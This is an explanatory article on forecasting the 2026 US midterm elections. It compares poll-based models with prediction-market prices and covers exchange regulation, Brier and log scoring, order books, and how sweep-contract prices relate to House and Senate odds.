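# Forecasting US midterm elections: prediction-market prices, polls and why they diverge

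## Midterm elections, polls, forecasts and prediction markets

A midterm election is the vote for Congress held halfway through a US president's four-year term. Voters fill all 435 seats in the House of Representatives, whose members serve two years, and about a third of the 100 seats in the Senate, whose members serve six. The main national question is which party will control each chamber. Statisticians estimate the probabilities from polls, while prediction markets produce their own through trading in contracts that pay a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. The two sets of probabilities often disagree. Traders expected a Republican wave in 2022, which did not happen, and favoured a Democratic sweep in 2026, which did.

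A party needs 218 seats to control the House. In the Senate it needs 51, or 50 if it holds the vice presidency, because the vice president breaks ties. In 2026, all 435 House seats and 35 Senate seats were on the ballot. Because Vice President JD Vance was a Republican, Republicans could keep the Senate with 50 seats, while Democrats needed 51, four more than they held. The other 65 Senate seats were not up for election, so the Senate result depended heavily on which states were voting. A party can therefore do well nationally and win the House but not the Senate.

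### A poll, a forecast and a price

A poll measures the share of a sample of people who currently prefer each candidate or party. National polls for the House usually use the generic ballot, a question about which party's candidate the respondent would vote for. A poll-based forecast is a statistical model that turns polls into a probability of winning. It usually also uses fundamentals, such as the president's approval rating, the economy and the tendency of midterm voters to punish the president's party. A market price is the amount at which traders are willing to buy and sell a claim on the result.

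People often confuse polls, forecasts and market prices, most commonly by reading a vote share as a chance of winning. A candidate who leads 52% to 48% in the final polls could have a chance of winning nearer 80% than 52%, depending on how large polling errors usually are. A market price of 75 cents for that candidate implies about a 75% chance of winning, so the 23-point gap between the price and the poll share doesn't represent support that pollsters overlooked.

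In Undark's *Prediction Markets Aren't Likely to Replace Polling*, the political scientist Christopher Wlezien, who likes and uses prediction markets, calls comparing them with polls "kind of silly" because it sets "a forecasting device" against "a preference-registering device". Courtney Kennedy, who oversees survey methods at the Pew Research Center, says in the same article that polls cannot foresee who will turn out or change their mind, and does not regard them as predictions. Kennedy also does not consult markets to learn what the public thinks, because traders' guesses about the public are no substitute for data from it.

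Both objections are sound, but they apply to raw polls. Once a model has converted the polls into a probability, its accuracy can fairly be compared with the market's, because both estimate the chance of the same outcome. The two estimates are not independent, though. Traders read polls and forecasts before they bet, so a price that agrees with a model may only reflect that model's forecast.

Polls, forecasts and prediction markets also differ in how well an outsider can check them. Pollsters publish sample sizes and margins of error, and forecasters can describe their methods, but a market shows one number. *A Bet Is Not a Poll* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2026) points out that a reporter can look up how much money changed hands but has no real way to audit the reasons for the price. In the same article, Nathaniel Rakich, a former senior editor at the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight,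 describes the price as "the conventional wisdom of the type of people who put bets on elections".

### What a $1 contract pays

A control contract pays if a named party wins a majority in one chamber, while a sweep contract pays only if the party wins both chambers. Suppose a contract on Democratic control of the House trades at 60 cents, and a trader buys 100 of them for $60. If Democrats win the House, the trader collects $100, a profit of $40. If they don't, the contracts expire worthless and the trader loses the $60. Another trader has bought 100 "No" contracts at 40 cents each, so the two stakes together make up the $100 that the winner receives.

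A trader who thinks the Democrats' chance is 70% expects to make 0.70 × $40 − 0.30 × $60 = $10 on the purchase. A trader who thinks it is 60% expects 0.60 × $40 − 0.40 × $60 = $0 and has no reason to buy or sell. That break-even point is why people read a 60-cent price as a 60% chance. Gerlacher and Cohen (2026) treat price and probability as the same thing in *Prediction markets*, a guide for lawmakers from the American Institute for Boys and Men. This is good enough as a first approximation, but fees, stake limits and the kinds of people who trade can all make the price differ from the probability.

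Traders can sell their contracts before election day. If good news for Democrats lifts the price to 75 cents, the trader can sell the 100 contracts for $75 and keep the $15 profit whatever the result. Some buyers want insurance and are not trying to forecast the election. Gerlacher and Cohen give the example of a company that fears higher taxes under a Democratic Congress and buys contracts on Democratic control. If Democrats win, the payout helps with the tax bill, and if they lose, the company has paid for insurance it didn't need.

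### The exchanges

Business faculty at the University of Iowa have run the Iowa Electronic Markets, the oldest of the modern American prediction markets, since 1988 for teaching and research. Anyone can open an account with $5 to $500. The market operates under a "no-action" letter from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal agency that regulates futures and similar contracts. The agency's staff promise not to recommend enforcement as long as the market keeps to terms that include the cap on stakes and a limit on how many traders can take part at once.

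PredictIt copied that model in 2014, under a CFTC letter to Victoria University of Wellington in New Zealand, and became popular with Americans who follow politics as a hobby. For years it limited each contract to 5,000 traders, who could each stake at most $850. In August 2022 the CFTC withdrew the letter and told PredictIt to close its positions by February 2023, according to CCH's *CFTC tells PredictIt to wind down non-compliant political betting markets* (2022). PredictIt fought the order in court and stayed open. In 2025 the CFTC dropped the 5,000-trader limit, which had kept newcomers out of popular contracts, and tied the stake limit to the legal maximum for an individual's campaign donation, $3,500 according to *CFTC Modifies Relief for Academic Prediction Market*.

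Polymarket, which opened in 2020, is a much larger business. Its customers trade in cryptocurrency and face no fixed cap. After settling federal charges that it had operated without registering, the company moved its main exchange offshore, outside US jurisdiction. It has since added a separate American app that must follow CFTC rules. According to the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *A Handful of Bettors Are Setting the Odds on the 2026 Midterms* (2026), 39,820 Polymarket wallets had bet on that year's congressional races by August 10. The top 1% of wallets accounted for 68% of the volume. One person can own several wallets, so there may be fewer bettors than wallets.

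Kalshi, based in New York, obtained a CFTC licence in 2020 as the first exchange devoted to event contracts. It is open to anyone aged 18 or over, and brokers such as Robinhood list its contracts alongside shares. Sport made up almost 90% of its trading in 2025. In a survey that Gerlacher and Cohen cite, 7% of men aged 18 to 24 had used Kalshi in the previous six months, compared with 3% of all Americans. Professional trading firms often take the other side of young men's bets. In November 2024, a Kalshi position could reach $100 million, while PredictIt, an academic market, still had its $850 cap, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *Elections Betting Pays Off, For Now* (2024).

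In Britain, betting on elections is ordinary licensed gambling. Betfair, which launched in 2000, and its smaller London rival Smarkets match customers who want to bet against each other and take a commission from the winners. Neither has a cap like PredictIt's, so customers can bet as much as others will accept. Both bar US residents, so their prices largely reflect the opinions of people outside the US. They quote decimal odds. At odds of 2.50, a winning £1 stake returns £2.50, and the implied probability is 1 ÷ 2.50, or 40%.

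### The ruling that opened election contracts

Until autumn 2024, no fully licensed American exchange could offer contracts on control of Congress. In 2012 the exchange Nadex tried to list contracts on a Democratic or Republican majority in each chamber, but the CFTC prohibited them. Kalshi filed similar contracts in June 2023, and the CFTC prohibited those that September.

The CFTC was relying on a 2010 law that allows it to ban event contracts that "involve" terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or activity that breaks federal or state law, if it also finds them contrary to the public interest. It argued that buying a contract on an election amounted to betting on it, that betting was gaming, and that many states outlawed bets on elections. It also worried that such markets could give people a reason to spread false information about a race.

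Kalshi sued. In September 2024 Judge Jia Cobb of the federal district court in Washington held that the CFTC could ban a contract for involving gaming or crime only if the underlying event did so. Because an election is neither a game nor a crime, the agency had no power to ban the contracts on those grounds. Cobb did not decide whether they were in the public interest. On October 2, about five weeks before the election, the D.C. Circuit (2024), the appeals court above Cobb's, allowed trading to go ahead. It declined to suspend her ruling because the CFTC had not shown that leaving it in force during the appeal would cause irreparable harm.

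The CFTC abandoned its appeal in May 2025, under new leadership, and has since adopted the other side's argument. Its proposed rule, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), shows why the old reading could not have been right. If a contract "involved" an activity only when trading it amounted to that activity, the ban on war contracts would never apply, because buying a contract is not an act of war. The final rule, which the agency approved on December 4, 2026, still focuses on the event that settles the contract, according to Gayed's *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (2026).

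Courts have not settled whether states can apply their gambling laws to Kalshi. Several states say that Kalshi is running an unlicensed gambling business, and Kalshi replies that federal regulation overrides their rules. The Ninth Circuit's decision in *KalshiEX, LLC v. Assad* (2026) left Nevada free to enforce its gambling laws against the company's sports contracts, but sent the dispute over election contracts back to the lower court. By November 2026, three appeals courts had divided on the wider question. In *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess*, the law professor Vladeck (2026) expected that the Supreme Court would have to settle it.

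### Scoring a probability

A single result can't prove a 70% forecast right or wrong as it can the prediction that "the Democrats will win", so judging the forecast requires a statistical test. The most intuitive test is calibration, which compares stated probabilities with how often the events happen. If a market priced 100 events at 70 cents and about 70 of them happened, it was well calibrated at that price. If 85 happened, it priced the favourites too low.

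Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. Suppose Democrats win 50 of 100 races. A forecaster who gives them a 50% chance in every race is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't show which races they are more likely to win. A second forecaster gives them a 90% chance in 50 races, of which they win 45, and a 10% chance in the other 50, of which they win 5. These forecasts are also perfectly calibrated, but far more useful.

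The Brier score distinguishes the two. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, averaged over events, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. In the 100 races, the forecaster who always said 50% scores 0.25, and the bolder one scores 0.09.

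The log score is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, so lower is again better. A 70% forecast scores −ln(0.7) = 0.36 if the event happens and −ln(0.3) = 1.20 if it doesn't. The log score penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. A wrong 99% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.98, twice that of a wrong 70% forecast. Its log score is 4.61, almost four times that of a wrong 70% forecast, and the log score of a wrong 100% forecast is infinite.

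Forecasters get their best expected Brier score and log score by stating the probability they believe. For the Brier score, if the true chance is *p* and the forecaster states *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*². Its slope with respect to *q* is 2(*q* − *p*), so the expected score is lowest when *q* equals *p*.

Both need many events to be informative, because a single result can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. If 70% forecasts are well calibrated, the favourite loses three times in ten. Readers tend to treat 70% as certainty, as Rakich complains, and then feel cheated when the favourite loses.

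One result does give some evidence about which forecaster is better. Suppose one forecaster gave the Democrats a 70% chance of winning, another gave them 40%, and they lost. The first had given that outcome a 30% chance and the second 60%, so the result favours the second by two to one. This evidence is weak, and a reader with good reasons to trust the first forecaster could reasonably continue to do so. The economist Rajiv Sethi made a similar point to Undark, counting the markets' success in calling the 2024 presidential race as a single data point.

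Gathering more than weak evidence about the accuracy of market prices takes a long time. Suppose events priced at 70% really happen 60% of the time. An observer would need about 84 independent events for that gap to reach two standard errors, the usual rough threshold. With one House control contract per midterm and a midterm every four years, that would take 336 years. Individual races supply more cases, but the results in 470 seats are not independent. When polls underestimate a party in one state, they tend to underestimate it in others, so a forecaster who trusted them will be wrong in many races for the same reason.

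## How polls and national conditions become a probability of control

The simplest midterm forecast needs no polls, because the president's party nearly always loses House seats. According to figures in Brookings' *Losses by the President's Party in Midterm Elections, 1862–2022* (2024), it lost House seats in 18 of the 20 midterms since 1946, and the average change was a loss of about 26 seats. It lost Senate seats less consistently, in 13 of the 20, with an average loss of between three and four seats. Woolley's *The 2022 Midterm Elections* (2022), an analysis for the American Presidency Project at the University of California, Santa Barbara, found similar average losses of 28 House seats and four Senate seats for 1934 to 2018.

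These counts give a rough probability. Democrats needed a net gain of three House seats in 2026, and the president's party had lost at least that many in 18 of 20 midterms (90%). They needed a net gain of four Senate seats, and the president's party had lost at least that many in 10 of the 20 (50%). But 20 elections is a small sample, and the counts don't account for how popular the president is or which seats are on the ballot. Forecasters add other data to judge whether a particular year will be better or worse than usual for the president's party.

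### Approval, the generic ballot and the economy

Presidential approval is the most familiar addition. According to Gallup's *Avg. Midterm Seat Loss 36 for Presidents Below 50% Approval*, which covers 1946 to 2006, the president's party lost an average of 14 House seats when approval was above 50% and 36 when it was below. Woolley found a correlation of 0.61 between approval and the change in House seats, and 0.45 for the Senate. Squaring these correlations shows that approval accounts for about 37% of the variation in House results and 20% in Senate results. Six presidents went into midterms with approval between 40% and 45%, yet their parties' House losses ranged from 13 seats to 63.

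The generic ballot is closer to the vote itself. The political scientist Carlos Algara, who collected these polls back to the 1940s, says in an interview in *What predicts midterm election results?* (Grossmann, 2026) that they reliably predict how many House seats a party gains, but predict Senate gains much less well. House seat changes have also followed the national House vote fairly closely. Brookings' *What history tells us about the 2026 midterm elections* (2025) compares the House vote in each midterm since 2000 with the vote two years earlier. In 2002 the margin moved by 4.3 points and eight seats changed hands, while in 2010 it moved by 17.4 points and 63 seats did. The other midterms fell almost on a straight line with these two.

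Researchers disagree about how much the economy affects midterm results. Woolley found no correlation between job growth and midterm seat changes, and only a weak one for inflation. Algara found that economic conditions added nothing once the model included presidential approval and the public's policy leanings. As Algara suggests, the economy probably still influences voters by affecting how they rate the president, so approval already includes most of its effect.

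### Ray Fair's model

Ray Fair, an economist at Yale, forecasts elections from the economy and uses no polls. His theory, described in *Explaining and Predicting the Two-Party Mid-Term House Vote Share* (Fair, 2026), is that voters judge the party in power by its economic record and choose the party they expect to leave them better off. The theory requires only some swing voters to vote this way. In *Presidential and Congressional Vote-Share Equations* (Fair, 2009), he estimated separate equations for presidential elections, House elections in presidential years and midterms, and found that the economy had similar effects in all three.

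The inputs are growth in output per person (G), inflation (P) and the number of recent quarters with strong growth (Z). Conversable Economist (2016) gives the equation for that year's House elections, when a Democrat was president:

Democratic share of the two-party vote = 44.09 + 0.372G − 0.385P + 0.540Z

An extra point of growth raised the Democrats' predicted share by 0.37 points, and an extra point of inflation lowered it by 0.39. The midterm equation has its own coefficients.

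*A Dragonfly's View of Election Day 2022* (Economist Writing Every Day, 2022) reports that Fair predicted Democrats would get 46.6% of the two-party House vote in 2022 and lose by 6.8 points. In his prediction, strong output almost exactly offset the harm from high inflation, so the predicted defeat came mainly from the usual penalty for holding the White House. Republicans won by about 3 points, so Fair was off by about 2 points of vote share, or 4 points of margin. That error is not unusually large, since Fair puts the standard error of the presidential equation at about 3 points of vote share, or 6 points of margin, in *Vote Equations*.

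Other forecasts without polls of the race also expected too many Democratic losses that year. Woolley predicted a loss of about 30 House seats and said a loss of fewer than 12 would be "very unexpected". The Center for Politics at the University of Virginia published a forecast of 42, based on ratings of individual districts and their electoral history. Democrats lost nine seats. Brookings credits the Supreme Court's decision to overturn *Roe v. Wade*, which had protected abortion rights, with bringing out Democratic voters. A model fitted to past approval ratings and economic data could not have predicted this effect.

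Such forecasts can also change quickly with the president's popularity. The political scientists Charles Tien and Michael Lewis-Beck predict House losses from presidential approval and income growth. In October 2025 their model predicted that Republicans would lose 28 seats, but by February 2026, after President Trump's approval had fallen, it predicted 49, according to the Center for Political Studies' *Prospects for the 2026 Congressional Elections*. Tien and Lewis-Beck (2026), in *Political Economy Forecasts*, then added local conditions, candidate quality and time in office, and gave a final range of 17 to 33 seats.

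### From polls to simulated elections

A poll-based forecast uses much of the same information but works race by race. The polling site FiftyPlusOne, which produces *Election forecast* (2026), and Silver Bulletin, run by FiveThirtyEight founder Nate Silver, have both published detailed accounts of their methods. The two follow much the same steps.

The forecaster starts by averaging the polls of each race, giving newer ones more weight. FiftyPlusOne also updates old polls for later movement in the generic ballot. It then adjusts for each pollster's lean, because some firms' results consistently favour one party by 1 to 4 points. It measures how far a firm's results are from the average in the same races and removes *n*/(*n* + 5) of that gap, where *n* is the firm's number of polls. The fraction is smaller for firms with few polls because their gap is more likely to be due to chance. If a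 firm's results run 4 points more Democratic than average, the correction is 2 points after five polls and 3.6 points after 50.

Polls of all adults or registered voters need another adjustment because many of those people won't vote. In early August 2026, adjusting for likely voters raised the Democrats' lead in Silver Bulletin's generic-ballot average from about 6.5 points to 8. FiftyPlusOne shifts polls paid for by campaigns and partisan groups by about 2 points against the sponsor's side and gives them about half the usual weight.

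Most House districts never have a public poll, so forecasters start from the national polls and the district's past votes. If Democrats lead nationally by 7 points and a district usually votes 5 points more Republican than the country, the starting estimate is a Democratic lead of 2 points. FiftyPlusOne then adjusts for any incumbent, and Silver Bulletin also uses polls from similar districts.

All this estimates how people would vote today. The president's party has usually lost more ground between summer and election day, with an average loss of 1.7 points after July 30 in FiftyPlusOne's data. A Democratic lead of 5 points at the end of July 2026 therefore became a forecast lead of 6.7 points, with a margin of error of about 4 points.

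FiftyPlusOne then adds the fundamentals of each race: the seat's past presidential vote, incumbency, the candidates' experience in elected office, their fundraising and the incumbent's earlier results. It also uses expert ratings, which sort races from safely Democratic to safely Republican. The experts tend to recognize national swings late. In the last five midterms, seats they still rated toss-ups 180 days before the election ended up favouring the party out of power by about 5 points, so FiftyPlusOne corrects for this too. It leaves out prediction-market prices because traders use forecasts like its own, and including the prices would make the reasoning circular.

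The model gives more weight to whichever estimate is more certain. In the textbook version, each estimate's weight is proportional to one over its squared standard error. Suppose that in July the polls of a Senate race show a Democrat ahead by 4 points, with a standard error of 8, while the fundamentals put the Republican ahead by 2, with a standard error of 6. The polls get 36% of the weight and the combined forecast is almost a tie. By October there are more polls and less time for opinion to change, so the polls' standard error might fall to 4. They would then get 69% of the weight, and the Democrat would lead by about 2 points. In a typical year, FiftyPlusOne's final House forecast is about 50% polls, 40% fundamentals and 10% ratings. Four months earlier, the fundamentals have the most weight.

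The last step is to simulate the election many times, with some errors shared across races. Suppose 36 House races are exact toss-ups. If they were independent, like coin flips, each party would win between 12 and 24 of them about 97% of the time. But if the polls are 3 points off in the same direction everywhere, one party could win nearly all of them. FiftyPlusOne therefore draws a random error for the whole country, then for each chamber, region, state, group of similar districts and individual race. It adds these errors to the forecasts, records who wins and repeats the process 40,000 times. The share of simulations in which Democrats win at least 218 House seats is their probability of controlling the House.

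### Turning a margin into a probability

A simpler calculation shows how the size of the error affects the probability of control. Suppose a forecaster expects Democrats to win the national House vote by 7 points, they need to win it by 2 to get a majority, and the forecast's standard error is 4.8 points. Democrats then have 5 points to spare, or 1.04 standard errors (5 ÷ 4.8). If errors follow a normal distribution, Democrats will fall more than 5 points short of the forecast about 15% of the time, so they have about an 85% chance of a majority.

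In general, the probability is Φ((*m* − *t*)/*s*), where *m* is the expected margin, *t* is the margin needed, *s* is the standard error and Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below the value in parentheses. The table keeps *m* at 7 points and varies *t* and *s*.

| Standard error | 2 points needed | 4 points needed | 6.5 points needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 95% | 84% | 57% |
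| 4.8 points | 85% | 73% | 54% |
| 7 points | 76% | 67% | 53% |

With 2 points needed, the chance of a majority ranges from 76% to 95%, although every forecaster in that column expects the same vote. FiftyPlusOne found a similar effect when it ran its model on data from the same stage of the 2018 campaign. Democrats had about the same polling lead as in 2026, and the median forecast was 230 seats in both years. But the range of likely results narrowed from 201 to 264 seats in 2018 to 211 to 253 in 2026, partly because voters had become more firmly attached to their parties. The model gave Democrats a 76% chance of winning the House in 2018 and an 85% chance in 2026.

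The 85% came from the forecast FiftyPlusOne published on August 3, 2026, which also had a median Democratic margin of 7 points, as in the example. But the margin Democrats needed was different. In FiftyPlusOne's simulations, they were underdogs in the House if they won the national vote by less than about 3.5 to 4 points. In the simple formula, a threshold of 3.75 points gives 85% only if the standard error is about 3.1 points. Readers therefore can't tell from the probability alone whether a forecaster expects a wide margin above the threshold with large errors or a narrow one with small errors.

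### Why the Senate odds were lower

The same forecast gave Democrats only a 55% chance of winning the Senate, with a median of 51 seats, the number they needed. To be favourites in both chambers, they needed a national margin of about 6 to 7 points, and the forecast margin was 7. The last column of the table, which uses a threshold of 6.5, gives probabilities of 53% to 57%, because the size of the error hardly affects the probability when the expected margin is so close to the threshold.

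The Senate threshold was higher because of the states where seats were up for election. Republicans were defending 22 seats and Democrats 13, but most of the Republican seats were in states Trump had won comfortably. FiftyPlusOne identified Alaska, Iowa, Texas, Ohio, North Carolina and Maine as the states most likely to decide control. After adding the Democrats' national lead to each state's usual lean, it still found Republicans ahead in the first four by an average of 6 points.

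Polls in those states were better for Democrats than this calculation implied. In Texas, the calculation put the Republican, Ken Paxton, 6 points ahead, while polls had the Democrat, James Talarico, ahead by 3. FiftyPlusOne treated such leads cautiously because early Senate polls are scarce and races tend to tighten, but Democrats polled better than the calculation implied consistently enough to make control of the Senate competitive.

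Democrats won both chambers in 53% of the simulations and only the House in 33%. Republicans won both in 12%, and in the remaining 2%, Republicans won the House and Democrats the Senate. This split was rare because when Democrats did well enough in the national vote to win the Senate, they almost always won the House too.

Academic forecasters also split over the Senate. Those in a special issue of *PS: Political Science & Politics* all expected Democrats to take the House, but most expected Republicans to hold the Senate narrowly, according to *Forecasting the 2026 US Midterms* (Scott, 2026). In the same issue, Tien and Lewis-Beck expected Republicans to lose six or seven Senate seats, more than enough for Democrats to take control.

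### Where the method breaks

The biggest danger to a forecast is an error that the polls share. In a poll of 800 people, chance alone gives the margin a standard error of about 3.5 points. Averaging 20 such polls reduces it to 0.8 points, but if all 20 reach too few Republicans, the average will be just as biased as each poll. Adjusting for pollsters' leans doesn't remove this bias, because it only brings the polls into line with one another. Forecasters also can't safely assume that the last error will recur. According to FiftyPlusOne, polls underestimated Republicans nearly everywhere in 2016 and 2020, but underestimated Democrats in 2012 and 2022.

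Simulations can include such errors, but modellers have to decide how large they are likely to be. FiftyPlusOne based its estimate on about 100,000 past forecast errors, one for each seat in each week. These came from about ten elections, so they included only about ten national errors. It allowed for this by making extreme errors more likely than a normal distribution would. In its tests on past elections, the favourite won 96.2% of House races from 2016 to 2024. But most House seats are safe, so that record is little help in judging whether an 85% chance of control is right.

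Forecasts of individual races are less certain when there are few polls. When a seat has no polls, FiftyPlusOne estimates what polls would show, with a range of about 9 points for a House race and 8 for a Senate race. Errors in individual races matter more in the Senate, where a few states can decide control. In the House, errors specific to individual districts tend to cancel out across dozens of close races.

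Unusual candidates are hard to forecast because the models learn from ordinary contests between a Democrat and a Republican. In Montana in 2026, the independent Seth Bodnar was polling far better than the Democrat. FiftyPlusOne's model initially ignored Bodnar and was, by the site's own account, "forecasting the wrong contest". The site then made Bodnar the main challenger in some simulations and the Democrat in others, but had to set the proportions by judgment. Maine's Democratic candidate, Troy Jackson, was a late replacement who had not yet filed a fundraising report. Silver Bulletin's older code would have treated the missing report as zero fundraising, so the site now estimates the figure. Models that use no polls are even more vulnerable to such errors. Ebanks, Katz and King warn in *ElectIt* that their poll-free version misses scandals and surprisingly strong challengers.

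Redistricting changes the number of votes a party needs. Brookings' *Democrats on track to outperform 2026 House forecasts* (2026) estimates that new maps made the median House district about 2 points more Republican. In the table, with a standard error of 4.8 points, raising the threshold from 2 points to 4 lowers the Democrats' chance from 85% to 73% without any change in voters' preferences. Forecasters can recalculate past presidential votes within the new boundaries, but it is harder to predict how much new constituents will favor an incumbent. FiftyPlusOne assumes that incumbents keep about 70% of their usual advantage, based on earlier redistricting. Two months before the election, estimates of the threshold still differed. German Marshall Fund's *The US Midterm Elections Enter the Homestretch* (2026) put it at about 3 points, while FiftyPlusOne put it at 3.5 to 4.

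## How the market price of a congressional sweep is formed

A forecaster estimates the chance of a sweep by counting the simulated elections in which one party wins both chambers. On an exchange, traders set the price by buying and selling a sweep contract, which is separate from the House and Senate contracts. Some traders may look at only one of the three. The prices stay roughly consistent because a large enough inconsistency would let someone lock in a profit.

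### From orders to a price

Kalshi and Polymarket each keep an order book, a list of offers to buy and sell that nobody has accepted yet. The highest price any buyer offers is the bid, the lowest price any seller will take is the ask, and the gap between them is the spread. Kalshi's *The Orderbook* gives an example in which buyers bid 71 cents for 75,000 Yes contracts and sellers ask 74 cents for 5,010. The same orders appear on the No side as a bid of 26 cents and an ask of 29, because selling Yes at 71 cents is equivalent to buying No at 29.

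News reports usually give a single number. Polymarket displays the midpoint between the bid and the ask, or the last trade if the spread is wider than 10 cents, according to its *Prices & Orderbook*. In Kalshi's example, the midpoint is 72.5 cents, but someone trading immediately pays 74 cents to buy or gets 71 cents to sell.

Traders set the opening price of a new Polymarket market. If one offers 60 cents for Yes and another offers 40 cents for No, their combined dollar pays for one contract of each kind, and the first Yes price is 60 cents.

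From then on the price depends on the marginal trader, someone who would buy or sell if the price changed slightly. In Kalshi's example, this could be a buyer who would pay 72 cents but not 74, or an owner who would sell at 74 but not at 73. A trader who is 95% sure of the result but has already bet as much as they are willing to risk no longer affects the price, so the midpoint is not the average opinion of everyone who has bet.

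The order book also shows that pushing this price up costs much less than pushing it down. Buying all 5,010 contracts on offer at 74 cents costs about $3,700 and raises the ask to the next seller's price. Pushing the bid below 71 cents means selling 75,000 contracts, which is the same as spending $21,750 on No contracts at 29 cents.

Many of the waiting orders come from market makers, who offer to buy and sell at the same time and hope to profit from the difference between the two prices. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett and O'Hara, 2026) cites Kalshi's estimate that big trading firms account for only about 5% of matched bids. More than 2,000 smaller market makers, some of them individuals, supply the rest. Kalshi gives designated firms lower fees if they promise to keep quoting prices. According to its *Initial Market Maker Program Terms and Conditions*, the purpose is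 to narrow spreads.

### How a poll or a news story moves the price

Suppose a new poll convinces a trader that the contract in Kalshi's example is worth 78 cents. The trader buys everything on offer at 74, then at 75 and 76, and stops when the next ask no longer looks cheap. Meanwhile, market makers who have read the same poll cancel their old asks so that better-informed buyers can't take them, and post new ones at higher prices. If everyone interprets the poll the same way, the price can jump with hardly any trading.

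A poll moves the price only if it differs from what traders already expected. In 2026 a New York Times/Portland Press Herald/Siena poll of Maine's Senate race put the Democrat, Graham Platner, ahead of the Republican incumbent, Susan Collins, by 49% to 47%. The price of a Democratic win there fell by 4 cents, to 58 cents, according to Pythia's *The New York Times calls Texas*. Pythia attributes the fall to traders having expected a slightly bigger lead. That is plausible, although a move of 4 cents in a day can have other causes.

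Bartlett and O'Hara cite research by Tsang and Yang on Polymarket's presidential contracts, which found that assassination attempts moved prices permanently while the effects of debates wore off. Heavy trading doesn't guarantee that a price change will last. Just before Kamala Harris lost the 2024 election, her price on the exchange run by the brokerage Interactive Brokers rose from 37 cents on Tuesday to 54 on Sunday, then slipped to 48 the same day (Fortune, 2024). Thomas Peterffy, the brokerage's founder, said that about $40 million of trading had accompanied an 8-point rise in one day, which he attributed to news reports.

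Traders with private information can also move the price, although the exchanges try to prevent this. Kalshi's *CONTROL*, the rules for its contracts on each chamber, bars candidates, members of Congress, paid campaign staff and employees of major polling organizations from trading. But Lang and Price (2026) report in *Inside the booming market for US midterm election bets* that Kalshi has suspended several candidates for betting on their own races, and that NPR found campaign staff betting on races they were working on.

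### The price of winning both chambers

Let *h* be the probability that Democrats win the House, *s* the probability that they win the Senate and *w* the probability that they win both. They can't win both chambers more often than they win either one, so *w* can't exceed the smaller of *h* and *s*. They win at least one chamber with probability *h* + *s* − *w*, and because this can't exceed 1, *w* must be at least *h* + *s* − 1. In full:

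max(0, *h* + *s* − 1) ≤ *w* ≤ min(*h*, *s*)

On one day in March 2026, Kalshi had Democrats at 84 cents to win the House and 51 cents to win the Senate. Those prices are consistent with a price for a Democratic sweep anywhere from 35 to 51 cents. If the two results were independent, the sweep would be worth 0.84 × 0.51, or 43 cents. Kalshi also listed contracts on all four combinations of House and Senate control. The table compares the prices of those contracts that day with what they would be if the two results were independent, and if they were as closely linked as the House and Senate prices allow.

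| Outcome | Price | Independent | Closest link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats win both | 50¢ | 43¢ | 51¢ |
| Democratic House, Republican Senate | 37¢ | 41¢ | 33¢ |
| Republicans win both | 14¢ | 8¢ | 16¢ |
| Republican House, Democratic Senate | 1¢ | 8¢ | 0¢ |

The sweep price was only a cent below its maximum. The usual measure of such a link is the correlation, which for two yes-or-no events is

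(*w* − *hs*) / √(*h*(1 − *h*)*s*(1 − *s*))

The March prices imply a correlation of 0.39, which is close to the maximum of 0.45 possible with one chamber at 84% and the other at 51%. The correlation could reach 1 only if the two events were equally likely. The estimate is rough, since a one-cent change in the sweep price changes it by about 0.05. Still, the simulations that FiftyPlusOne published in August imply a similar figure, about 0.34.

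The March prices implied a 98% chance that Democrats would win the House if they won the Senate (50 ÷ 51). Their chance of winning the Senate if they won the House was only 60% (50 ÷ 84).

A contract on a Democratic Senate with a Republican House cost only 1 cent because Democrats needed a better national result to win the Senate than to win the House. That outcome was rare in FiftyPlusOne's simulations for the same reason. To win only the Senate, Democrats would have to do unusually well in a few Senate states and poorly elsewhere. The 1-cent price can't show how unlikely that is, because Kalshi's control contracts trade in steps of one cent. A contract with a 0.3% chance of paying might trade at the same price as one with a 1% chance.

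The four prices add up to $1.02, although exactly one of the contracts will pay $1. Dividing each price by the total converts it to a probability, which lowers the sweep from 50% to 49%. The adjustment was larger for Robinhood's *2026 Congressional Balance of Power*, where the four outcomes were priced at 63, 30, 13 and 3 cents, a total of $1.09. Dividing by that total lowers the sweep from 63% to 58%.

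### Why Senate races move together

The Senate price depends on how closely the individual races are linked. In *Prediction markets missed Brazil; U.S. midterms are the big test*, published in The Highland County Press, Thomas Rietz, a finance professor at the University of Iowa, compares the races to the weather. If Fairfax, Washington, Baltimore and Annapolis each have a 25% chance of rain on the same day, it will rain in one of the four on average, but a band of showers tends to hit all of them or none.

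Senate races tend to move together because the candidates share a president, an economy and a set of polling errors. Suppose Democrats need to win four particular races and have a 70% chance in each. If the races are independent, the chance of winning all four is 0.7⁴, or 24%. If Democrats always win either all four or none, it is 70%. Real races are somewhere in between. If half the variance in each race's error is common to all four, and the errors follow a normal distribution, the chance is about 41%. A trader who multiplied the prices of the four races would price the Senate contract much too low.

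The link matters less for a party that is ahead if it has several routes to a majority. In 2026 Democrats needed a net gain of four seats and had six main targets. For simplicity, the table assumes that they have the same chance in every race and lose none of their own seats.

| What Democrats need | Independent races | Races that always move together |
|---|---|---|
| All four races, 70% chance in each | 24% | 70% |
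| Four of six races, 60% chance in each | 54% | 60% |
| Four of six races, 40% chance in each | 18% | 40% |

In the last row, Democrats are underdogs everywhere and need several upsets at once. Several independent upsets are unlikely, but a single national swing could produce them all.

The two Georgia runoffs of January 2021 are an extreme example of correlated races, because the same voters decided both on the same day. Fortune (2021) reported that betting odds compiled by the data scientist Thomas Miller favoured both Republicans until a few days before the vote, then turned against both. Democrats won the races by 1.6 and 0.8 points and took control of the Senate. If each race had been a 50% chance for Democrats, treating the two as independent would have put their chance of winning both at only 25%.

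### Arbitrage between related contracts

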